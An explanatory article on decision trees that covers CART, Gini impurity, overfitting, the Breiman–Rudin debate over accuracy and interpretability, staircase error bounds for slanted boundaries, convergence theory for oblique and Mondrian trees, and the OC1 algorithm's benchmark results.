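# Accuracy and transparency in decision-tree models

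## How decision trees work and what makes one readable

A decision tree predicts something about a case, such as whether a borrower will repay, by running the case through a sequence of simple tests. Each test usually compares one feature of the case with a fixed value. Computer scientists and statisticians, working in parallel, developed the standard algorithms for building trees around the 1980s. Trees remain among the most common tools for tabular data, in which each column is a feature with its own meaning. The simple tests let a person read a small tree from top to bottom, but they also limit what the tree can represent, because tests on one feature at a time can only divide the data into rectangular blocks. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2001 about how much accuracy people give up by insisting on a model they can read.

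### A tree for loan applications

Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trained a small tree on simulated bank data to decide whether an applicant should get credit:

```
Does the applicant already have a loan?
  yes -> deny
  no  -> Is the balance at least 10,354.5?
           no  -> deny
           yes -> Is the applicant older than 26.5?
                    no  -> deny
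                    yes -> approve
```

A 31-year-old applicant with no loan and a balance of 14,000 answers no to the first test, then passes the balance and age tests and gets the credit. A 24-year-old with the same finances fails the age test, and anyone reading the diagram can see that age alone made the difference.

A tree's internal nodes are the points where it applies a test, and the root is the internal node at the top. Its leaves are the end points, where it gives a prediction. Depth is the largest number of tests on any path from the root to a leaf. The loan tree has three tests, four leaves and a depth of three. Size can grow much faster than depth. A tree of depth ten can have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, although each applicant passes through at most ten tests.

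### Growing a tree from data

The thresholds in such a tree come from past cases. The best-known method for finding them is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone published in 1984. An example with ten invented applicants shows how it works.

| Applicant | Existing loan | Balance | Age | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 14,000 | 45 | deny |
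| 2 | yes | 3,000 | 52 | deny |
| 3 | yes | 22,000 | 31 | deny |
| 4 | yes | 17,000 | 38 | deny |
| 5 | no | 6,000 | 41 | deny |
| 6 | no | 16,000 | 23 | deny |
| 7 | no | 11,000 | 29 | approve |
| 8 | no | 15,000 | 34 | approve |
| 9 | no | 19,000 | 48 | approve |
| 10 | no | 25,000 | 57 | approve |

CART looks for the test that best separates the classes, here "approve" and "deny". It measures how mixed a group is by the Gini impurity:

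Gini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

where p₁ to pₖ are the shares of the k classes in the group. The number equals the chance that two random draws from the group (with replacement) belong to different classes. It is 0 for a group with only one class and, with two classes, at most 0.5.

Four of the ten applicants got credit and six did not, so the impurity at the root is 1 − (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.48. Splitting on whether applicants have an existing loan creates two groups. All four applicants with a loan were refused, so that group's impurity is 0. Of the six without a loan, four got credit and two did not, so that group's impurity is 1 − ((4/6)² + (2/6)²) = 0.444. The average impurity, weighted by group size, is (4/10 × 0) + (6/10 × 0.444) = 0.267, so the split lowers the impurity by 0.48 − 0.267 = 0.213.

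CART makes the same calculation for every feature and every possible threshold, typically the midpoints between neighbouring values. No threshold on balance or age lowers the impurity of these ten applicants by more than 0.08, so CART puts the loan test at the root. It then repeats the search within each group. Among the six applicants without a loan, a balance threshold of 8,500 and an age threshold of 26 do equally well, and CART can take either. After both tests, every leaf contains a single class. The resulting tree has the same shape as Marton's but somewhat different thresholds. This is unsurprising because any balance threshold between 6,000 and 11,000 would fit these ten applicants equally well.

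This procedure is greedy because at each node CART takes the split that looks best at that moment and never revises it. It therefore passes over splits that look mediocre now but would allow excellent ones later. This limitation is accepted because searching for the best tree is computationally hard. The review *Decision trees* (2023) notes that finding the smallest tree that fits a data set perfectly is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Finding an optimal tree, one proven to do at least as well on the training data as any other tree of the permitted size, takes a much more elaborate search.

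### Accuracy on new cases

Training accuracy is the share of correct predictions on the cases used to build the tree. Test accuracy is the share on cases the builder set aside, and it better predicts how the tree will perform in use. Overfitting occurs when a tree fits chance patterns in the training cases, which makes its training accuracy higher than its test accuracy.

Marton's thesis includes an example designed to compare how closely different algorithms fit their training data, and it also illustrates overfitting. Marton generated twenty imaginary Titanic passengers, giving those aged 20 or under with a fare above 50 a 60% chance of survival and everyone else a 20% chance. CART, with a maximum depth of three, produced a tree that classified 85% of the twenty correctly. But one leaf predicts survival for everyone older than 81.5, based on a single survivor aged 83. For passengers under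 18.5, the tree predicts that those with low fares survive and those with high fares die, which reverses the rule behind the data and is based on four children. Under the probabilities Marton states, this tree would be right about 65% of the time on new passengers, while predicting death for everyone would be right about 73% of the time.

Overfitting is usually limited in one of two ways. The algorithm can stop splitting early, for instance when a node contains too few cases to support a conclusion, or it can grow a large tree and then prune the branches that do not improve predictions on data outside the training set. CART prunes with cross-validation, which holds back a different part of the data in each of several rounds. According to *Decision trees*, researchers have tried many stopping and pruning rules and found none that consistently beats the rest, though the choice can matter a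 lot on a particular data set. Pruning also makes the tree shorter, so up to a point it improves both accuracy and readability.

### Boxes and slanted cuts

Each path through the loan tree is a list of conditions joined by "and". The "approve" leaf covers applicants with no loan, a balance of at least 10,354.5, and an age above 26.5. In a plot with one axis per feature, those conditions mark out a box with sides parallel to the axes. Every leaf has its own box, and the tree makes the same prediction everywhere inside it. Together, the boxes fill the space without overlapping.

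The boxes follow from the form of the test. An axis-aligned split compares one feature xⱼ with a threshold τ:

xⱼ ≥ τ

An oblique split compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ τ

The boundary of an oblique split is a straight line at any angle when there are two features, and a flat surface when there are more. An axis-aligned split is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero.

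Suppose a bank approves everyone whose savings are at least as large as their debts. One oblique split, savings − debts ≥ 0, expresses this rule exactly. An axis-aligned tree, which tests one variable at a time, can only approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase of many small steps. Axis-aligned splits fit other rules better, such as those that depend on whether someone already has a loan. In Marton's simulated bank data, the tree split that yes-or-no variable once, while a neural network distinguished among values between 0 and 1, which no applicant could have.

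Oblique splits are also harder to read. A loan officer can interpret "savings minus debts", but probably not a weighted sum of twenty features, some in years and some in dollars. A tree with oblique splits may therefore be harder to follow even if it has fewer nodes.

### Many trees at once

An ensemble combines the predictions of many trees. A random forest grows each tree on a random sample of the training cases, considers only a random subset of the possible tests at each node, and predicts new cases by a vote among the trees. Boosting adds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier ones, and sums their outputs. Both methods reduce the influence of chance quirks in any one tree and usually predict better than a single tree, but they replace one diagram with dozens or hundreds.

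### What it means to read a model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished several properties that people call "interpretable". A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. The loan tree is easily simulatable. A model is decomposable if each of its parts makes sense separately, as when a node in a medical tree picks out all patients with a diastolic blood pressure above 150. Decomposability also depends on the features, because a reader can't make sense of a test on an anonymous or heavily processed column, however simple the tree is.

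Trees complicate the idea of simulatability, because the whole model can be enormous while each path stays short. A clerk could explain a single refusal from a tree with a thousand leaves, even though nobody could take in the whole tree. Lipton therefore denied that trees are interpretable by nature, and suggested that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a later comparison of current methods, takes this into account by limiting the depth of its trees so that they count as simulatable. It classes models that add up separate effects of the features as decomposable, even where nobody could compute the total by hand.

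The alternative is to leave a black box as it is and explain it afterwards. A black box is a model too large or complex for a person to follow, such as a forest or a neural network. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes two popular tools for explaining one. LIME fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour around one case, and SHAP divides a prediction among the features by a rule from cooperative game theory. Another option is to train a small tree, called a surrogate model, to copy a forest's predictions.

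In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining a black box with a surrogate model. She argues that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, so any explanation worth having must be wrong somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the original on 90% of cases misdescribes it on the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are. Her argument seems right, but such explanations can still be useful. A forest can still show which features matter most, and *Decision trees* counts forests as highly interpretable in that limited sense. A readable tree shows more than that, since the diagram is the model. Tests with human readers are needed to settle whether people make better use of it.

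### Breiman and Rudin on the trade-off

Breiman (2001) wrote in *Statistical Modeling* that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". Breiman, who had helped create CART and had recently developed random forests, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He based the trees' A+ on experience. He had once shown Colorado judges a large tree of trial delays that included a split on District N, and on the way out he heard one judge say he had known District N was dragging its feet.

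Breiman compared single CART trees with forests on ten data sets. The forests made fewer errors on all ten, but the margins varied widely. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter-recognition task and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data. On diabetes data it fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%, which is little reason to give up a readable model.

Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and looking for the reasons later. He argued that a model's purpose is to give accurate information, and that a simple model that predicts badly may give false information. In data on 155 hepatitis patients, a forest had an error rate of 12.3%, compared with 17.4% for logistic regression, a standard model built on a weighted sum. Breiman then shuffled the values of each variable in turn to see how much the forest's errors rose. He found two variables that were each nearly as informative as the whole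 set, both of which the usual way of interpreting the logistic regression had missed.

Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features. Rudin argued that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on such data after careful preparation. In a project on power failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm did.

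In a reply to Breiman, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argued that Breiman's B grade applied to CART and not to decision trees in general. CART does not optimise any overall objective, so it may miss a small and accurate tree that exists. Breiman had noticed that removing 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error, and he named this abundance of equally good models the Rashomon effect. Rudin used this observation against him, arguing that if very many models are about equally accurate, some of them are likely to be simple. The argument applies best to noisy problems, where the same features can go with different outcomes, as in predicting who will commit another crime. It applies much less to recognising objects in images, where the answer is fixed and complex models are clearly more accurate. Breiman's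 results for letters and diabetes fit that distinction, though two data sets are limited evidence.

Some of the evidence for Rudin's side concerns models other than trees. Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac told Breiman in 2001 that an additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought this case was an exception, while Rudin considers it the norm. The scorecard was decomposable, but it had 162 weights and a person could hardly have worked through it by hand, so its performance does not show that a tree of depth three would have done as well.

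Rudin's argument also requires that simple models can approximate the complex ones well enough. A small axis-aligned tree may be unable to do this when two classes meet along a slanted line, however thorough the search. Breiman's comparison does not show why the single trees did worse. A gap between a readable tree and a black box can come from the shape of the splits, a limit on the tree's size, the greedy search, or the use of one tree instead of an ensemble. Only a better search would close the gap without making the model harder to read. Oblique splits, a deeper tree or an ensemble would each reduce the transparency that was the reason for choosing a small tree.

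## How many splits a slanted boundary takes

A simple geometric problem shows the effect of the splits' shape alone. Suppose that points are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and that a point belongs to class 1 if x₂ > x₁ and to class 0 otherwise. The boundary is the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. This is the bank's rule about savings and debts, with both amounts rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the data are unlimited and contain no noise. Every axis-aligned tree still has some error, even if a perfect search found it, and elementary geometry gives the exact size of that error.

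### The first split

A vertical cut at x₁ = t divides the square into a left part of width t and a right part of width 1 − t. Class 1 makes up a share 1 − t/2 of the left part and (1 − t)/2 of the right part. With these shares, the Gini impurity of the two parts, weighted by their widths, comes to

average impurity = (1 − t + t²)/2

Before the cut the impurity is 0.5. The formula reaches its minimum at t = 0.5, where it equals 0.375, and a horizontal cut at 0.5 does equally well. So the best axis-aligned split removes only a quarter of the impurity, and a tree that stopped there would misclassify a quarter of the square. The oblique split x₂ − x₁ > 0 removes all of it. (Some patterns are worse for a first split: on a two-by-two checkerboard, no single axis-aligned cut gains anything.)

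### The smallest possible error

More splits reduce the error, but only at a fixed rate. Suppose the diagonal crosses a leaf over a horizontal length l. It rises at 45 degrees, so it also climbs a height l, and the leaf therefore contains a square of side l with the diagonal running from corner to corner. The diagonal divides this square into two triangles of area l²/2, one in class 1 and the other in class 0. The leaf predicts only one class, so it misclassifies at least one of the triangles.

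The leaves cover the whole square without overlapping, so their crossing lengths add up to 1. If L numbers add up to 1, the sum of their squares is smallest when each equals 1/L, and the sum is then L × 1/L² = 1/L. Halving this gives the bound for any axis-aligned tree with L leaves:

error ≥ 1/(2L)

The argument assumes nothing about how the tree came about, so it applies to CART and to an optimal tree alike.

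A tree can reach the bound by splitting the square into k vertical strips of equal width, then splitting each strip once at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. It predicts class 0 below each of these cuts and class 1 above. Each of the 2k leaves misclassifies a right triangle with legs of length 1/(2k), and together these triangles cover 1/(4k) of the square, which is 1/(2L). Four strips give 8 leaves and an error of 6.25%, while an error of 1% takes 25 strips and 50 leaves. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg described the result as a "staircase-like structure" in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, and the name "staircase approximation" also comes from this shape.

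| Leaves | Smallest possible error | Smallest possible depth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 1 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 2 |
| 8 | 6.25% | 3 |
| 50 | 1% | 6 |
| 1,024 | 0.05% | 10 |

Each extra level of depth can halve the error, but the tree soon becomes hard to understand as a whole. The 50-leaf tree contains 49 tests, and none of them shows that the class depends on which of two numbers is larger.

CART does not quite find the best staircase. After the first cut at x₁ = 0.5, it cuts the left half at a height of about 0.32 because this leaves a purer group above the cut than the best four-leaf tree's cut at 0.25 does. With the mirror-image cut on the right, CART's four leaves misclassify 13.4% of the square, compared with 12.5% for the best four-leaf tree. Greedy search therefore adds about one percentage point of error at this size, but almost all of the total error comes from the shape of the splits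 combined with the limit on leaves.

A tree with one oblique split has two leaves and no error. Its test just compares two numbers, so it is also much easier to read than the axis-aligned tree.

The 45-degree diagonal is a hard case for axis-aligned splits. If a straight boundary crosses the square from left to right and rises by a height v, the same argument gives a minimum error of v/(2L). A line that rises only from 0.45 to 0.55 needs five leaves for an error of 1%, a tenth of what the diagonal needs. A short axis-aligned tree may therefore be accurate enough when the boundary depends mostly on one feature, even if it is slightly tilted.

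For axis-aligned trees, doubling the number of leaves also roughly halves the error on a smooth curve, because the curve is almost straight inside a small leaf. Oblique splits cannot match a curve exactly, as they can a straight boundary, but their error falls faster as splits are added. A regular 16-sided polygon drawn inside a circle misses 2.6% of the disc, and a 32-sided one misses 0.6%, so doubling the number of straight cuts divides the error by about four.

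### More features and more leaves

The staircase gets much more expensive when the boundary depends on more features. With three features, the boundary is a slanted plane inside a cube. The strips become square columns of width h, and the tree cuts each column once, at the height where the plane passes through it. The error is proportional to h, because the plane rises or falls by an amount proportional to h within a column. The number of columns is 1/h². With d features it is 1/h^(d−1), so an error of e takes on the order of

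e^−(d−1)

leaves. No cleverer arrangement of boxes can improve on that order if the boundary depends on every feature. The proof follows the one for the square, with the area of boundary inside each leaf taking the place of the crossing length.

Halving the error therefore doubles the number of leaves with two features, quadruples it with three, and multiplies it by 512 with ten. Features that have no effect on the boundary don't count towards d, since the tree doesn't need to split on them.

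Unlimited data would make a huge tree affordable, at least to a computer. With limited data, many small leaves lead to overfitting. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, worked out the price of a leaf for regression trees, which predict a number by averaging the outcomes in each leaf. They assumed that one sample determines the splits and a separate sample of n cases sets the averages. The expected squared error is then at least

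(average variation of the true value within leaves) + Lσ²/(2n)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Splitting a leaf lowers the first term and adds σ²/(2n) to the second. A split is worthwhile only if it captures more real variation than that. CART's pruning rule has the same form, with a fixed charge for every leaf, and this result helps explain why such a charge makes sense.

A slanted boundary therefore requires many leaves, which spreads the training data thinly among them. A full depth-ten tree has 1,024 leaves and could in principle draw the diagonal almost perfectly, but 2,000 training cases would give each leaf only about two.

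### Adding the right feature

Adding a column containing x₂ − x₁ solves this problem and keeps the tree readable. The diagonal becomes a threshold on that column, so a single axis-aligned split at 0 classifies every point correctly. In the bank example, the new column is savings minus debts.

Ratios do the same for other slanted lines. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of yearly income. On a plot of debt against income, that boundary is a line through the origin with a slope of 0.4, and an axis-aligned tree would need a staircase of splits to follow it. With a column for debt divided by income, the tree needs only one split, at 0.4. A second split at 0.2 would add a less steep line through the origin. Thresholds on a difference produce parallel lines, so a column for income minus debt would not help much with a rule based on the ratio.

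Even a boundary in ten dimensions can have a readable form. Murthy and colleagues built an artificial test problem with ten features in which the class depends on whether

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ < x₆ + x₇ + x₈ + x₉ + x₁₀

If the first five features were kinds of debt and the last five kinds of asset, this would be a test of whether a person's net worth is positive. Adding a column for net worth would let one split replace a staircase of splits that grows 512-fold each time the error halves.

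It is hard to know which column to add. Ten features have 45 pairwise differences and a hundred have 4,950, not counting ratios, unequal weights or sums of three features. Trying them all gives the algorithm more chances to find a split that fits the training data by accident. Adding a column works best where people in the field already use a particular quantity, as lenders use debt-to-income ratios. Elsewhere an algorithm has to find the weights, and the resulting combination may not mean anything to people.

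### A theorem about learning from limited data

The staircase argument concerns what a tree can represent. O'Reilly (2024), in *Statistical Advantages of Oblique Randomized Decision Trees and Forests*, proved a related limit on what a tree can learn from a finite, noisy sample. The proof is about Mondrian trees, which divide the data at random into patterns like Piet Mondrian's grid paintings. Theorists often study them as a simpler substitute for CART, whose splits depend on the data in ways that are hard to analyse.

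Mourtada, Gaïffas and Scornet (2018), in *Minimax optimal rates for Mondrian trees and forests*, describe how to grow one:

1. Start with a box that contains all the data, and a clock at zero.
2. Wait for a random time. The average wait is 1 divided by the sum of the box's side lengths, so large boxes tend to split sooner.
3. If the clock has passed a preset limit λ, called the lifetime, leave the box whole. It becomes a leaf.
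4. Otherwise choose a feature at random, with a probability proportional to the length of the box along that feature, and cut the box at a random point along that side.
5. Go back to step 2 for each of the two pieces, with the clock still running.

The tree uses the outcomes in the training data only at the end, when it sets each leaf's prediction to the average outcome of the cases inside it. A longer lifetime, λ, produces more and narrower leaves. Mourtada and colleagues proved that with d features, the expected number of leaves in a cube with sides of length 1 is exactly (1 + λ)^d. With λ = 9, that is 100 leaves for two features, 1,000 for three and ten billion for ten.

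O'Reilly considered a more flexible version in which each feature i has a weight ωᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. A larger weight makes the tree cut more often along that feature. The outcome in the theorem is a plain weighted sum of the features plus noise,

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + a_dX_d + noise

where every aᵢ differs from zero and the features are spread evenly over the unit cube. The expected squared error of a single weighted Mondrian tree is then at least

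Σᵢ aᵢ²/(2λ²ωᵢ²) × (1 − 2/(λωᵢ) − 1/(λ²ωᵢ²)) + σ² / (1 + c·n/(λ^d·ω₁ω₂…ω_d))

where σ² is again the noise variance, n is the number of training cases and c is a constant that depends only on d.

The first part of the error comes from leaves that are too wide. A leaf's typical width along feature i is on the order of 1/(λωᵢ). Since the outcome changes with every feature, the leaves must be narrow in every direction to make this part small. The second part comes from leaves that contain too few cases. If leaves are narrow in all d directions, there are an enormous number of them, so each contains little data. Changing the weights ωᵢ doesn't help, because favouring one feature makes the leaves wider along the others.

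If all the leaves have width h, the first part is proportional to h² and the second to 1/(n·h^d). The best compromise sets h to about n^(−1/(d+2)), and the error then shrinks no faster than

n^(−2/(d+2))

This is the general rate for difficult functions of d features when the only assumption is a limit on how steep the function is. An axis-aligned Mondrian tree's rate therefore doesn't improve when the true relationship is a straight line.

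Oblique trees can gain a great deal. A weighted sum is the simplest example of a ridge function, meaning a function that depends on the features only through one or a few weighted sums of them. O'Reilly proved that if the number of those sums is s, an oblique Mondrian tree that splits in nearly the right directions has an error that shrinks at the rate

n^(−2/(s+2))

The construction is similar to adding a column. It first computes weighted sums of the original features, then grows an ordinary Mondrian tree on those sums.

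For ten features, one relevant sum and 10,000 training cases, the axis-aligned rate gives 10,000^(−1/6), or about 0.215. The oblique rate gives 10,000^(−2/3), or about 0.00215, which is a hundred times smaller. An axis-aligned tree would need 10¹⁶ cases to match that. These figures ignore constant factors, so they show how quickly the errors shrink, not the error of any particular tree.

The axis-aligned tree can narrow its leaves only to about 0.46, or barely two per feature, and even this produces about 2,150 leaves with fewer than five cases each. The oblique tree needs to cut in only one direction, so it can use about 22 slices, each 0.046 wide and containing more than 400 cases.

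The advantage depends on having the right directions, and O'Reilly did not study how to find them. To achieve the full rate, the error in the directions must shrink at least as fast as n^(−1/(s+2)), which is about 0.046 in the example. Somewhat less accurate directions would still be useful. With a direction error of 0.1, the formula gives about 0.007, which is three times the ideal figure but far below 0.215.

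### How far the theorem reaches

The lower bound applies to regression, where an outcome that is a weighted sum varies inside every leaf, so every leaf contributes some error. Classification can be easier because leaves away from a sharp boundary between two classes can be perfectly accurate, however large they are.

It also applies only to single trees. Averaging many trees can smooth out the steps in their boundaries, and Mourtada and colleagues proved that Mondrian forests have better convergence rates than single Mondrian trees when the true function is smooth enough.

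A more serious limitation is that Mondrian trees are split without regard to the outcomes, whereas CART uses the outcomes to place its boxes. Tan and colleagues had already proved that better placement does not escape the bound when the true function is linear and the features are independent. Their result covers every axis-aligned tree that sets its leaf averages with a separate sample, even if its builder knows the true function and chooses the best possible boxes. If d features have an effect, the error cannot shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+2)). At that rate, halving the error with ten such features takes 64 times as much data.

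The theory was tested in simulations where the outcome was the sum of either 10 or 20 of 50 features, plus noise. It predicts that error shrinks in proportion to n^−0.17 with 10 features and n^−0.09 with 20, where n is the sample size. CART trees that used a separate sample for the leaf averages came close to both rates. Ordinary CART, which uses the same sample for the splits and the leaf averages, had larger errors that shrank at a similar rate, but it also had only half as much data.

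Tan and colleagues attribute the problem to the way a leaf makes its prediction, and they explicitly rule out the greedy search as the cause. Each leaf averages only its own cases, so the tree never uses the fact that a feature has the same effect everywhere. A method designed to add up separate effects uses all the cases to estimate each one. For a given accuracy, the number of cases it needs grows roughly as the number of relevant features to the power 1.5, while the number the tree needs grows at least exponentially. This explanation fits the geometry, because the function's slant forces the tree to use so many separate leaves.

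### Oblique trees that look at the outcomes

O'Reilly's favourable result for oblique trees assumes that someone supplies good directions. In *Convergence Rates of Oblique Regression Trees for Flexible Function Libraries*, Cattaneo, Chandak and Klusowski (2023) studied the more practical case in which the tree finds the directions from the outcomes, choosing at each node the oblique split that most reduces the squared error. They allowed the true function to be approximated by any sum of ridge functions, a family that includes neural networks with one hidden layer.

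Their main theorem bounds the expected error of a tree of depth K. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is a sum of three parts:

(misfit of the best sum of ridge functions) + V²/K + 2^K·p/n

Here V measures how much that sum of ridge functions varies in total, p is the number of features and n is the number of cases. Greater depth reduces the second part slowly and increases the third quickly, since the number of leaves can double at each level. The best depth is therefore proportional to log n. If the true function is exactly a sum of ridge functions, the error is at most on the order of 1/log n. The search for splits only has to come within a fixed factor of the best split often enough.

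That guarantee is broad but weak. Halving 1/log n requires squaring the sample size, such as from 10,000 cases to 100 million. Chi (2025), in *Optimizing High-Dimensional Oblique Splits*, calls the rate slow. It does not by itself show that oblique trees beat axis-aligned ones, because 1/log n eventually shrinks more slowly than any fixed negative power of n, including the n^(−1/6) that limits axis-aligned trees with ten relevant features. The 1/log n result is only an upper bound, so oblique trees may do much better, but the theorem does not prove that they do.

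Cattaneo and colleagues obtained a much faster rate by adding assumptions. The tree must find the best oblique split at every node, no leaf may hold far more than its share of the cases, and the function's variation within the leaves must stay under control as the tree gets deeper. A number q, which must be greater than 2, describes this last condition. The error then shrinks, apart from a logarithmic factor, as

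(p/n)^(2/(2+q))

If q is close to 2, this rate is nearly the square root of p/n, about the known rate for neural networks on the same functions. Quadrupling the data would then roughly halve the error. The authors argue that q should be no larger than the number of features for smooth functions, but they don't prove that it is close to 2 in cases of practical interest. Finding the best oblique split is also NP-hard, so the fast rate applies to a tree that may be impossible to compute on large problems.

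The results extend to two-class classification, because minimising Gini impurity is then equivalent to minimising squared error. The probability of class 1 has to be a sum of ridge functions with limited variation. The diagonal problem meets this condition, since the probability depends only on x₂ − x₁ and jumps once, from 0 to 1.

Cattaneo and colleagues conclude that accuracy and interpretability need not always conflict. Their theorems support the claim about accuracy under the stated conditions, but the claim about interpretability assumes that oblique trees are readable. The fast rate allows every split in those trees to combine all p features. Cattaneo and colleagues suggest restricting the weights to whole numbers, which doesn't reduce accuracy because some whole-number weights can reproduce any division of the training cases. A test such as 2 × savings − 3 × debts is easier to read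 than one with long decimals, but the whole numbers may have to be large, and the test may still combine many features.

Limiting the number of features in each split would help the reader more. Chi analysed trees with such a limit and found a trade-off between accuracy and computing time. Allowing more features per split lets a tree learn more complicated functions, but the time needed to learn a function grows at least in proportion to the number of feature combinations of the size that the function requires. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 17 trillion combinations of ten.

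## Trees with slanted splits, tested on real data

One oblique split can replace a staircase of single-variable splits if the boundary is straight and its direction is known. With real data, an algorithm has to estimate the direction from limited, noisy data, and the true boundary may not be slanted. Researchers have compared the two kinds of tree since the 1990s, and their results range from large gains for oblique trees to large losses.

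### Why good oblique splits are hard to find

With n training cases and d features, there are at most n·d different axis-aligned splits, because a threshold on one feature can divide n cases in only about n ways. CART can try all of them. Oblique splits are far more numerous. Any d cases determine a flat boundary that passes through them, and tilting it slightly can put each of those cases on either side. The number of different oblique splits can therefore be as high as

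2^d · C(n,d)

where C(n,d) is the number of ways to choose d cases from n. For 100 cases and two features, this gives 19,800 oblique splits and 200 axis-aligned ones. For 4,192 cases and 14 features, the size of an astronomy data set discussed below, it gives about 10⁴⁴ oblique splits and 58,688 axis-aligned ones.

Finding the oblique split that misclassifies the fewest cases is NP-hard, so practical algorithms look for a good split, which may not be the best one. Oblique trees can therefore have a kind of error that axis-aligned trees don't. CART may choose splits that turn out badly further down the tree, but it always finds the purest axis-aligned split at each node.

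### How OC1 searches

Murthy and colleagues built one of the best-known oblique tree programs, OC1 (Oblique Classifier 1), in 1994. At each node it does the following:

1. Find the best axis-aligned split by trying them all, and use it as the starting point.
2. Adjust the weights of the split one at a time, giving each the value that makes the two groups purest while the others stay fixed. Continue until no change to a single weight helps.
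3. Choose a random direction that changes all the weights together, and move the split by the best distance in that direction. If this makes the groups purer, return to step 2. Otherwise try another direction, up to five in all by default.
4. Start again from a random split, and repeat steps 2 and 3. The default is 20 starts.
5. Use the best oblique split found if it is purer than the best axis-aligned one. Otherwise use the axis-aligned split.

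Step 2 is quick because it reduces a problem with many dimensions to one dimension. Suppose the split is savings − w × debts > 0 and the program is adjusting w. An applicant with savings of 9,000 and debts of 6,000 passes the test if w is below 1.5 and fails it if w is above 1.5. Each applicant has a switching point like this, equal to savings divided by debts. If two refused applicants have switching points of 0.25 and 0.6 and two approved ones have 1.5 and 2, any w between 0.6 and 1.5 separates the classes. The program only has to sort the switching points and try one value in each gap, so it tries n − 1 values for n cases.

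A search that adjusts one weight at a time can get stuck when an improvement requires changing two weights together. Breiman and his co-authors included a version of this search in CART in 1984, but it had no random steps to get it unstuck. OC1 addresses this problem with random jumps and restarts. In the worst case, it takes longer than an axis-aligned method by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of n.

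### Results on six data sets

Murthy and colleagues tested OC1 on six real data sets. In two of them, the task was to tell stars from galaxies using 14 measurements from telescope images. One of these had 2,462 relatively bright objects and the other had 4,192 dim ones. The other four data sets covered breast cancer (683 patients, nine features), iris flowers (150 plants, four features), house prices around Boston (506 areas, 13 features) and diabetes (768 women, eight features).

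They ran five-fold cross-validation ten times with different random divisions, so each result is an average over 50 trees. The comparison included CART, the similar greedy program C4.5, and a version of OC1 restricted to axis-aligned splits. The table gives test accuracy, followed by the average number of leaves.

| Data set | OC1 | OC1, axis-aligned only | CART | C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright stars and galaxies | 98.9% (4.3) | 98.1% (6.9) | 98.5% (13.9) | 98.5% (14.3) |
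| Dim stars and galaxies | 95.0% (13.0) | 94.0% (29.3) | 94.2% (30.4) | 93.3% (77.9) |
| Breast cancer | 96.2% (2.8) | 94.5% (6.4) | 95.0% (11.5) | 95.3% (9.8) |
| Iris | 94.7% (3.1) | 92.7% (3.2) | 93.8% (4.3) | 95.1% (4.6) |
| Housing | 82.4% (6.9) | 81.8% (8.6) | 82.1% (15.1) | 83.2% (28.2) |
| Diabetes | 74.4% (5.4) | 73.8% (11.4) | 73.9% (11.5) | 71.4% (56.3) |

The two versions of OC1 give the cleanest test of split shape, since they share a purity measure and pruning method. Allowing oblique splits raised accuracy on all six data sets, by 0.6 to 2.0 percentage points, but the gains on housing and diabetes were smaller than the normal variation between repetitions. The effect on tree size was clearer, with oblique splits cutting the number of leaves by 38% to 56% on four data sets.

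C4.5 was slightly more accurate than OC1 on iris and housing, so even a good oblique search did not always beat axis-aligned splits. Oblique splits found by a weaker search could do worse than axis-aligned ones. On the dim objects, the 1984 oblique version of CART reached 92.8%, compared with 94.2% for ordinary CART.

### The cost of a poor search

The best tree for a real data set isn't known, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy a search has missed. Murthy and colleagues therefore also used artificial data, including the ten-feature problem described earlier, which a tree with one oblique split and two leaves solves exactly. They generated 2,000 cases without noise and varied how much randomness OC1 could use.

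| Random steps allowed | Test accuracy | Leaves | Splits tried per tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 67.0 | 2,756 |
| Up to 20 jumps | 91.5% | 55.2 | 3,824 |
| 20 restarts | 95.0% | 25.6 | 24,913 |
| Both | 97.2% | 13.9 | 30,366 |

Without randomness, OC1 misclassified a tenth of the cases and built a tree with 67 leaves, although the perfect tree had two. All of that error came from the search and the limited sample. With ten restarts and up to 200 jumps, OC1 consistently found the right split.

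Another program, Linear Machine Decision Trees (LMDT), did better on this problem, with 99.7% accuracy and 2.2 leaves after trying about 9,000 splits. It fits the weights of a linear classifier at each node, which works well when a single flat boundary separates the classes. But on a square divided into five slanted stripes, LMDT reached only 89.6% accuracy with 42 leaves, while OC1 reached 99.6% with between five and six leaves. The search method can therefore greatly affect an oblique tree's accuracy and size, even when the data suit oblique splits perfectly.

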